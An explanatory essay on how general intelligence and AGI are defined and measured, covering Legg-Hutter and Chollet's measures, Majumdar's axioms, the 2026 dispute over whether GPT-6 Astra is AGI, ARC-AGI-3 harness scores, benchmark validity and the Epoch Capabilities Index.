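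Legg and Veness gave a different defence, arguing that AIXI will score well on any machine if it can first practise on sample environments, which Leike and Hutter's proofs do not allow. But this defence covers only very powerful agents, and Legg and Veness accepted that the choice of machine matters for more limited ones.

They also built a working test that generated random programs in a language with eight commands, treated each program as an environment, and averaged an agent's rewards. Random generation weights the environments automatically, because each extra bit in a program halves its chance of being drawn. On runs of 100,000 steps, an agent that acted at random scored zero, and five learning algorithms ranked in the order the researchers expected, with an approximation of AIXI first. On shorter runs, the approximation of AIXI no longer ranked first, but the order of the others stayed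 the same. Small changes to the machine, such as more symbols or a different order of output, had little effect on the results.

This suggests that the problem Leike and Hutter later proved possible need not arise in an ordinary case. The evidence still comes from one language, as Legg and Veness acknowledged, and minor variations on that language are much more alike than Lisp and Prolog are. They also checked the test mainly against their prior opinion of which algorithms were more intelligent, much as psychologists first trusted Binet's scale because it agreed with teachers.

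Other researchers ran a related test in very small artificial environments, and people did no better than a simple learning algorithm. Legg and Veness suspected that the environments had a simple random structure that suits algorithms better than people. Anyone who blames the environments because they are sure that people are more intelligent than that algorithm is using a prior view of intelligence to decide which environments count.

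*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes a similar point about usefulness. An agent that starts with a lot of knowledge about Earth does better here than AIXI, and nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Legg and Veness considered a reference machine that resembles the real world, so that each challenge would have roughly its real-life probability. Such a machine would make the score more relevant to people, but building it would require describing the world in enough detail.

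### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

François Chollet made human tasks part of the definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience, and how far the tasks require it to go beyond what it has met. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes the measure as the speed of skill acquisition divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the system needed. A simplified version that includes the difficulty of generalising is:

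intelligence = the average, over the tasks in scope, of (skill reached × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Skill in the formula means skill in new situations. In Chollet's set-up, the system first trains on a task and produces a "skill program", a frozen version of what it can do on that task. The tester then tries the skill program on situations that did not appear in training. If an algorithm trains a neural network to play one video game, the algorithm is the intelligent system and the trained network is the skill program it produces.

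Who counts as more intelligent can depend on the choice of tasks. Legg and Hutter mention that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than by other senses. Suppose a person and a rat can both fully master two puzzles, one visual and one based on smell. Suppose also that both puzzles have a difficulty of 1 and both learners have 10 units of prior knowledge. The person needs 10 units of experience for the visual puzzle and 90 for the smell puzzle, and the rat needs the reverse. The person's efficiency is 1/20 on the visual puzzle and 1/100 on the smell puzzle. If only the visual puzzle is in scope, the person is five times as intelligent as the rat, but if both puzzles are in scope, they are equally intelligent.

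Chollet argued that a measure of intelligence must have a defined scope, and that human tasks are the only scope researchers can meaningfully assess at present. He explicitly rejected Legg and Hutter's attempt at a single absolute scale. He accepted that very different kinds of intelligence could exist and be valuable, but his measure would not detect them.

Testers need to account for prior knowledge because otherwise developers can get a high score by building in the answers. A program with 90 units of built-in knowledge that masters the visual puzzle after 10 units of experience has an efficiency of 1/100. If the tester ignores the built-in knowledge, the efficiency appears to be 1/10, and the program looks better than the person.

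To compare people and machines fairly, Chollet proposed tests that assume only the knowledge people are born with. He took his list of that knowledge from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology, which covers objects and elementary physics, agents with goals, small numbers and simple arithmetic, and basic geometry. The tests therefore exclude language, arrows, and concepts such as "cat". He designed his ARC benchmark of grid puzzles this way. He granted that psychologists have not established exactly what people are born with.

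Classifying what is innate is harder. Chollet counted inborn strategies for learning as part of intelligence, but put inborn knowledge about the world in the denominator of his measure. He conceded that the boundary is subjective, because knowledge also helps with learning. The ability to find one's way around a flat space, for example, could be classified as either. Reclassifying it would change a system's score without changing how the system behaves.

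Chollet's measure also depends on a reference machine, since the full version defines its quantities in terms of program length and assumes a fixed universal machine. This probably matters less to him than to Legg and Hutter, because he said that many definitions could be valid and that he wanted a useful one rather than the "one true" one.

People also disagree about whether "intelligence" means efficiency. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion is just efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence. Ng treats efficiency as a separate dimension, so a system can be highly intelligent and slow to learn. His own definition leaves open who judges a system's performance. A model's pictures in the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli might satisfy ordinary viewers but not professional animators.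 Ng adds that judges can't verify a performance more precisely than their own margin of error.

### Axioms for general intelligence

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that such choices are unavoidable for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI of roughly human breadth and level. He defines AGI as a relation between an agent and a set of possible tasks, a probability distribution for how likely each task is, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as computing power and time. An agent must satisfy nine axioms to count as AGI relative to those four elements.

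| Axiom | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| Breadth | Perform adequately on all but a tolerated share of tasks |
| Adaptivity | Become competent at a new task after limited practice |
| Transfer | Do better on new tasks because of experience with earlier ones |
| Compositionality | Usually manage two tasks combined if it can do each alone, without an explosion in cost |
| Robustness | Rarely get much worse when a task changes in permitted ways |
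| Autonomy | Pursue goals from general descriptions, without reprogramming for each task |
| Tool use | Perform better on average with tools than without them |
| Calibration | Express confidence that matches its rate of success |
| Constraint adherence | Perform adequately while rarely breaking set rules, such as safety rules |

Each axiom needs a threshold or a tolerance, and the choice of axioms is debatable. For example, a system that did every task perfectly without tools would fail the tool-use axiom, because tools couldn't improve its average.

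Majumdar first proves that the same agent can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof compares a distribution containing only a task the agent does well with one containing only a task it does badly. This shows that the distribution matters in principle, but not how much the result would vary between reasonable distributions, since a single task isn't a reasonable test of generality.

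For his second result, Majumdar says that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution of tasks can destroy an agent's status as AGI, but his proof supports a weaker claim. Suppose the breadth axiom tolerates failure on 5 per cent of tasks. For any agent that fails at least one possible task, Majumdar mixes more of that task into the distribution until it makes up over 5 per cent, and the agent then fails the axiom. The proof therefore requires a change larger than the tolerance.

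How fragile an agent is therefore depends on its margin. An agent that fails 4 per cent of tasks stops counting as broad once a little over 1 per cent of the probability moves to tasks it fails, while one that fails 1 per cent still counts as broad under any shift of less than 4 percentage points. Majumdar's theorem against universal robustness has a similar weakness. The robustness axiom tolerates harm to performance on a certain share of tasks, but he counts it as broken if a permitted change harms performance on any share above zero. The theorem therefore holds only when the tolerated share is zero.

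In the third result, Majumdar concludes that no procedure can examine every agent's code and always determine correctly whether the agent meets the axioms for AGI. Nor could an AI system certify itself and all its possible successors this way. The conclusion follows from Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science. The theorem implies that no program can take the code of any other program and always determine correctly whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

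Rice's theorem concerns programs with no limit on their running time. If there were finitely many tasks and every agent had to finish within a fixed time limit, a tester could in principle run each agent on every task, so the result needs conditions that rule out this case.

Even where it holds, it has little bearing on ordinary testing, which doesn't aim at a perfect verdict on every possible agent. Suppose a tester draws 100 tasks at random from the stated distribution. An agent that fails at least 5 per cent of tasks in that distribution has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing all 100. If an agent does pass them all, the tester can say with some confidence that its failure rate on that distribution is below 5 per cent. Majumdar's relativity result matters more here, because the conclusion may not hold for the tasks that users bring.

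### Comparisons that survive the choice

Majumdar concludes that claims of AGI are undefined unless they specify a distribution of tasks. He also allows a range of distributions, which is often easier to defend. In the toy case, an agent that earned 0.95 in both environments and matched X and Y everywhere else would beat them on every reference machine, so people who disagreed about the weights would have no reason to disagree about that agent. They would still disagree about X and Y, but the formula makes clear that the disagreement is about how much each environment should count.

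One system can be called more intelligent than another under every weighting of the environments only if some environments are left out. Leike and Hutter proved that when the set includes every computable environment, no agent does at least as well as another in all of them and better in at least one. This is because, for any agent, there are environments that reward exactly what it does and punish everything else. Researchers therefore have to choose which environments to leave out, and mathematics doesn't determine that choice.

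## Artificial general intelligence: several definitions applied to one model

Any definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) must specify which tasks count, which people the machine is compared with, and what threshold it must reach. Those choices became a public dispute in September 2026, after OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters to decide for themselves whether the model qualified as AGI and added "I think we're there", according to TNW's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived", according to TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

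Neither Brockman nor Huang defined AGI or gave a test for it. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before Astra's launch, Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing" and guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". Fortune (2026) reported that Huang had already said in March that AGI existed, but he was answering a podcaster who had asked whether AI could start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion. TechSpot reported that, on an earnings call shortly before Astra's release, he described AGI as a senseless milestone.

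### Whom the machine has to match, and at what

Under OpenAI's charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that such a system must both be good at many kinds of work and do them without a person directing every step. The comparison is with the people who do the work now, but the charter doesn't say how to measure "most" work. A system that outperformed people in jobs accounting for 60 per cent of all working hours but only 40 per cent of all wages would pass if measured by hours and fail if measured by wages.

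OpenAI has also described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans the systems would be smarter than, at what, and with what tools or memory. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), she also objected to the charter's wording, because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward.

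In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed rating AI systems by level instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* lists the levels as no AI, emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. An emerging system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A competent system does at least as well as the median adult who has the relevant skill, an expert system reaches the 90th percentile of such adults, a virtuoso system reaches the 99th, and a superhuman system outperforms everyone. The researchers rated narrow systems separately from general ones, which have to perform at the stated level across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They already classed the ChatGPT of 2023 as emerging AGI, so under their scheme, asking whether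 a system is AGI requires specifying a level.

The most detailed proposal is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which requires an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this testable, the researchers took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists developed over more than a century by analysing which test results correlate. The researchers adapted their tests from ones psychologists give to people. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 counts as AGI. The table gives their scores for two earlier OpenAI models.

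| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the abilities equal weight to favour breadth. That is reasonable, but other weights would give different totals. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together made up half the score and the other seven abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would get 68. The weights don't affect which systems reach 100, since that takes full marks on everything. They only affect how far away a system seems to be, so a score of 57 doesn't show that GPT-5 had come 57 per cent of the way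 to AGI. The list of abilities also describes a typical educated adult more than it describes the minimum for general intelligence. For example, a deaf professor would lose most of the marks for auditory processing.

Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues use a less demanding definition, and argued in *Nature* in 2026 that current language models already have general intelligence. They compare the models with individual people, none of whom does everything well. They require competence in many fields with enough depth in each, but not perfection, mastery of every task or a mind that works like a human one. People judge one another to have general intelligence from conversation, examinations and work, and Chen and colleagues think consistency requires the same judgment of a machine that does as well. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object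 that claims like this rest on confusing high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world.

One of those critics, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, had made a bet in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about ten tasks that AI might be able to do by the end of 2027:

- follow a new film and summarise it without inventing anything
- do much the same with a new novel
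- write short biographies without made-up facts
- write legal briefs without made-up cases
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check
- write books of Pulitzer quality with little or no human help
- write screenplays of Oscar quality on the same terms
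- make scientific discoveries of Nobel quality on the same terms

According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), Marcus and Brundage treated success at eight or more of the ten tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Only seven tasks are below prize level, so a system has to complete at least one of the three prize-level tasks. Hardly any human could pass. Marcus also co-wrote the ten-ability definition, which requires only what an educated adult can do, so a system could meet one standard he helped write and fail the other.

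### Two scores on the same day

The most widely quoted evidence about Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, the third benchmark in the series that Chollet began with his grid puzzles. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is, and then reach it. The score depends on whether the player finishes the game and how many actions the player needs compared with people.

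ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published two scores for Astra on the day of its launch. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same plain interface. With this harness, the model keeps only its own written notes between moves. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations to fit its context window.

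The two runs also used different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts, but that difference explains very little of the gap. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter.

In July, before Astra's release, OpenAI had complained about the harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which described its effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After each move the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so Sol could see which moves it had made but not the plan behind them. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and summarised the record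 instead of cutting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. They argued that these are the settings that matter to users, because OpenAI uses them in its own products.

Astra's two scores measure different things. It scored 62.7 per cent working from its own notes under the same conditions as its rivals, so this is the score to compare with Sol's 7.8 per cent. The 99.9 per cent score is for Astra combined with OpenAI's memory features. Many reports compared that score with Sol's, and TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did too. Other software may raise other models' scores as much. Strands Agents, a project that makes such software, claims to have raised the score of Claude Opus 5, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if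 it is correct, low scores on this benchmark had a good deal to do with memory.

The adapter seems to make the comparison with people fairer in one respect, because human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and Astra has not yet met that criterion.

ARC Prize also had to choose a human baseline. It tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, used the median number of actions among those who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96 per cent of levels. OpenAI estimated in July that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games, so a score close to 100 is probably far above an ordinary player's.

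ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", which is close to Chollet's measure. The games test exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning in small worlds with fixed rules and definite goals, and most human skills have neither. The series is meant to find things that people can learn and machines can't, so a high score shows only that these games no longer reveal such a gap.

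ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it is not changing the standard after a machine has met it, which sceptics are often accused of doing. It also admitted that it had wrongly expected machines to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games. Astra's efficiency is therefore evidence of progress on the ability Chollet cares about most.

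### Applying the definitions to Astra

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra's published results with a long list of proposed tests. It found no generally accepted test of AGI, and nobody had run several of the proposed tests on Astra. For Turing's imitation game, the only evidence it could cite came from earlier GPT models. It also warned against crediting one system with another's work. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, but a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only formalised and checked it.

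The table lists each definition alongside the evidence. The verdicts are based on the definitions as written, and the people who proposed them might disagree with some of the verdicts.

| Definition | Who the machine has to match | Threshold | Evidence on Astra | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | People doing the work now | Better at "most" economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Benchmarks of office and computer tasks, no result for work as a whole | Undecided |
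| Google DeepMind's levels | Skilled adults | For "competent", the median across a wide range of tasks | No percentile results | Yes at the "emerging" level, undecided above it |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Full marks on ten abilities | No published score found | Undecided |
| Chen and colleagues | Individual people | Many fields, with enough depth in each | Strong results in many fields | Yes |
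| Marcus and Brundage | Anyone from a filmgoer to a Nobel laureate | Eight of ten tasks | No full test, partial evidence on two tasks | Not shown |
| ARC Prize | People learning any skill | As efficient as people | 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on one kind of game | Not shown |

Of the results Business Standard lists, the most relevant to the charter are 72.6 per cent on a test of operating a computer, 59.3 per cent on realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on automating multi-step workflows. These figures don't measure how often a competent employee would have succeeded, so they can't show whether Astra outperforms people, who might score even lower.

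The evidence is partial for the video game and mathematical proof tasks on the Marcus-Brundage list. Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3's puzzles is some evidence that it could learn a commercial video game, though such games are much larger. Formalising one proof, even a very hard one, does not show that Astra could formalise every proof in the literature.

A score for Astra on the ten abilities would settle more than any other missing result, but part of it would depend on whether the tester counts a scratchpad as memory. GPT-5 scored 0 out of 10 points for storing new long-term memories. Brockman argues that it doesn't matter whether a system keeps memories inside its network or writes them in a scratchpad and reads them back. Hendrycks and colleagues designed their tests to look for the underlying ability, because a system can often complete a general task by compensating for an ability it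 lacks. After watching the same performance, a tester who counts the scratchpad as memory might give Astra many of the 10 points, while one who considers it a way around missing memory might give it none.

### The same facts and opposite verdicts

These results suggest an argument that AGI is not something anyone could measure:

1. Two people can accept every published result about Astra and still disagree about whether it is AGI.
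2. If they accept the same facts, their disagreement is not about the facts.
3. Whether a system has crossed a measurable threshold is a question of fact.
4. AGI is therefore not a measurable threshold.

Some of the people in this dispute do fit the first step. Someone who uses Chen and colleagues' standard and someone who uses Marcus and Brundage's could agree on everything Astra has done and still disagree about whether it is AGI. They are also unlikely to converge, because more test results would not change either standard.

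But the second step overlooks that people who accept every published result can still disagree about how tests that nobody has run would turn out. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra didn't fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Anyone with access to Astra could check this prediction by comparing it with an eight-year-old on such tasks, or by giving it the ten-ability tests.

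The conclusion is also too broad. "Full marks on the ten abilities" is a measurable threshold, or nearly so once testers agree on how to treat the scratchpad. The same goes for "eight of these ten tasks, as judged by this panel". AGI has no measurable threshold when the term is left undefined, as it was when Brockman and Huang used it. According to a report that Siegler quotes, Brockman described AGI at the launch briefing as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Johnson cites the lack of a stable definition as her reason for not believing that Astra has achieved AGI, but it is an equally good reason not to confidently deny that it has.

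### A vague destination

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has replied to such arguments that a vague destination is still a destination, and that disagreement about it naturally grows on arrival. *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It’s Near*, an essay from January 2025, makes a similar case using the analogy of a holiday in New York. Travellers who live far away easily agree to buy plane tickets there, and their plan is meaningful even though it is vague. As the holiday approaches, they discover that some meant the state and others the city, or that one had Brooklyn in mind and another a particular Broadway theatre.

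The argument from opposite verdicts leaves out that the choice of definition matters only once a system meets some definitions and not others. A system like Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist meets none of the definitions in the table, so nobody had to choose between them. Disagreement over Astra is what one would expect if it had come close to the kind of system that all the definitions describe.

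People would also disagree about AGI even if it were not arriving. Experts already disagreed about what intelligence is in 1986, when no machine was close to satisfying most of their definitions. Publicity and money can multiply disputes, since a chip maker and a critic with a bet to win both have reasons to join in. So the number of people arguing is poor evidence that AGI is near. Better evidence is that some published definitions, with thresholds set beforehand, are now plausibly met.

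The holiday comparison also assumes that the places people have in mind are close together. The policy researcher Helen Toner writes that the differences between definitions of AGI once seemed as if they might hardly matter in practice. If machines had advanced smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, they would have met all the definitions at about the same time. If progress is uneven, machines may meet different definitions years apart, and a system can come much closer to one while hardly moving towards another.

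As a rough check, seven of the ten ability scores rose between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and none fell. GPT-5 is therefore ahead under any weighting that counts at least one of those seven, so people who disagree about what AGI is can agree that GPT-5 was nearer to it. That supports Irving. But mathematics went from 4 points to full marks while long-term memory storage stayed at zero, which supports Toner. A definition that emphasised mathematics would have put the arrival of AGI in 2025, while one that emphasised memory would have shown no movement.

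Irving's reply therefore works against the claim that AGI means nothing, because people can still use a vague concept to judge which way they are going, but it doesn't establish when AGI arrives. Someone preparing for more capable systems may not need a date, and it would make little difference to them whether Brockman's threshold fell at Astra or one model later. A contract whose terms change when AGI exists does need a date, and OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly resorted to a profit figure to determine it.

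## What capability benchmarks and indices measure

Brockman and Huang left AGI undefined, but most researchers who publish a benchmark do define what they want to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks to find out how well their designs supported the researchers' claims. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189 papers, and an AI model narrowed these to 522. A team of 29 experts then kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about what the researchers wanted to measure, the tasks, the scoring and their claims.

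Of the 445 papers, 78.2 per cent defined what they measured. The reviewers judged 47.8 per cent of those definitions contested, meaning that the concept, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. So about 41 per cent of the papers gave a widely accepted definition. Only 16.0 per cent used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models, so most gave readers little help in telling a real lead from chance. Of all the papers, 53.4 per cent offered some evidence of construct validity.

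A second reviewer independently coded 46 of the review's papers, and agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Experts therefore agree only moderately on questions such as whether a definition is contested. The review also covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Bean and colleagues examined one benchmark, GSM8K, in detail. It contains school-level mathematics word problems, and its designers presented it as a test of multi-step mathematical reasoning. A model has to understand the text, work out which steps to take and do the arithmetic, but it is marked only on whether its final answer exactly matches the stored one. If one model misreads a quarter of the problems and another miscalculates a quarter of them, both score 75 per cent, even though they need different improvements.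 The designers gave their own model a calculator to remove the arithmetic, but the benchmark doesn't require one, so testers who leave it out will get different scores. Models also do significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because some models had seen the originals in training.

Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics questions, but they question its use as a measure of logical reasoning. Even a narrow claim can be too broad if the questions come from an unusual source. For example, exams that ban calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score on them doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers.

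### One factor across many tests

If most benchmarks draw on some of the same skills, models that do well on one should tend to do well on others. People show this pattern on mental tests, and in 1904 Charles Spearman proposed that a general factor, *g*, explains it. Factor analysis, which grew out of such work, is a method for finding a small number of underlying quantities that could reproduce the correlations between tests.

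Language models show a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models' scores on ten common benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance. This result mostly restates the correlations between the benchmarks rather than revealing how models work. If every pair of tests had the same correlation *r*, one factor would account for exactly the share *r* of the variance, so 75 per cent means that a typical pair of benchmarks correlates at roughly 0.75.

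Earlier studies found different numbers of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three, which it called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), that study used 29 models, and its tests had an average correlation of 0.56. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found a general factor that accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance, along with a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing.

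Small samples make some of these results hard to interpret. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in five benchmarks across 19 models. The same paper reports a correlation of 0.04 between a coding benchmark and a test of difficult general knowledge, and concludes that the two skills are nearly independent. But it accepts correlations based on as few as five models. With five models, a measured correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.87 and 0.89.

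Even a strong factor in a large sample doesn't show that any single model has a general ability. Factor analysis compares models with one another, so it describes only how they differ. Suppose three companies each sell a system made of two programs that share no parts, one for mathematics and one for translation. The richest company makes both programs good, the second makes both mediocre and the poorest makes both bad. Mathematics and translation scores will correlate almost perfectly across the three systems, and a factor analysis will find one strong factor, which reflects the companies' budgets. Yet deleting a system's mathematics program would not affect its translations.

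Real language models are not built from separate programs like this, but they differ in size, training data and release date, and any of these could raise many scores at once. In the 2023 study that found a general factor, models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) scored higher on that factor, though with diminishing returns. That result is equally consistent with a single ability that grows with size and with many separate abilities that all benefit from size.

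A researcher could tell these apart only by changing one model, for instance by training it further on mathematics and checking whether its translations also improve. The absence of a factor doesn't show that models lack a general ability, either. If every model had exactly the same general ability, that ability would produce no factor, because the models would not differ in it. The same limits apply to correlations across people. On Borsboom and colleagues' causal account of validity, a test measures a factor only if the factor exists and produces the scores, and correlations alone can't establish that.

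### How item response theory puts models on one scale

An index can put models on a single scale without settling what the scale represents. The usual method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Item response theory treats ability as a latent variable, which is a quantity that nobody observes but that researchers estimate from the pattern of results. In its version with one ability, the chance of a correct answer is:

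P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the test-taker's capability, D is the question's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success rises as C passes D. When C equals D, the chance is 50 per cent. The method estimates all three together and relies on some models having taken more than one test. If one model has taken only an easy test and another only a hard one, the scores of a third model that took both show how much harder the second test is, so the first two models can be compared.

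The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, so P becomes the expected score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes it, and Epoch AI's *Overview* says that it combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
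|---|---|---|
| Expected score of a model at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A benchmark whose scores rise more steeply with capability is better at separating similar models, but only over a narrower range of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks of different difficulty, so it can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if no single benchmark is informative about both. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and used a formula to compare the models despite the missing scores.

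Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't really capture a model's capabilities, and that they assumed it could for simplicity. Their formula's prediction errors show where this assumption fails. The formula underestimated Anthropic's Claude models on a coding benchmark and overestimated them on one that involves images, while it did the reverse for some of Google's Gemini models. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

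### What the units do not mean

The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty wouldn't change the predictions, nor would multiplying every capability and difficulty by ten and dividing every slope by ten. Epoch therefore had to choose a scale, and it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Like calendar years, ECI values have no true zero, so GPT-5's 15 per cent higher score doesn't mean it is 15 per cent more capable. Epoch calls absolute ECI values "meaningless by themselves", and they can't be read as IQ scores.

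Epoch says that differences do carry meaning, and that in theory a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. That depends on the formula as well. Replace each capability and difficulty by its exponential, so that *c* = e^C and *d* = e^D, and the formula becomes:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (*d* ÷ *c*)^α)

Both scales give the same expected scores and the same order of models, but equal steps in C are equal percentage increases in *c*. A steady yearly gain in points on the C scale is therefore exponential growth on the *c* scale, and no benchmark score could show which description is correct.

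This matters for claims that progress is speeding up. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal research in the autumn of 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR found that the company's scores on its own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The ratio would be the same if Epoch or Anthropic had chosen a different zero or point size, because both growth rates would change by the same factor. But it depends on measuring progress in C instead of *c*, since even steady progress appears to accelerate on the exponential scale.

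According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautioned that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine much of the basis for METR's wider conclusions.

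### How the average picks the winner

Any index also needs a rule for weighing a model's strengths against its weaknesses. For example, one model might score 90 on coding and 30 on law, while another scores 58 on both.

| | Coding | Law | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 90 | 30 | 60 | about 52 |
| All-rounder | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |

The specialist scores higher on the arithmetic mean, which is the sum of the two scores divided by two. The geometric mean is the square root of their product. The all-rounder scores higher on it because one low score reduces it sharply, and a zero on either test makes it zero.

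Which mean to use depends on the work. A firm with equal numbers of coding and legal jobs would get 60 per cent of them right with the specialist and 58 per cent with the all-rounder, so the arithmetic mean ranks the two correctly. If every job instead has a coding part and a legal part, and success on one doesn't affect success on the other, the specialist completes 27 per cent of jobs (0.9 × 0.3) and the all-rounder about 34 per cent, so the geometric mean ranks them correctly.

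Item response theory also weights the tests. In its standard form, when two models answer the same questions, each test counts in proportion to its slope. The specialist leads by 32 points on coding and trails by 28 on law, so it loses if the law test's slope is more than about 1.14 times the coding test's. Epoch's calculation differs in detail, but it also gives more weight to benchmarks that provide more information about capability. This is a sensible statistical rule, but the weights don't reflect whether anyone cares more about law than about coding.

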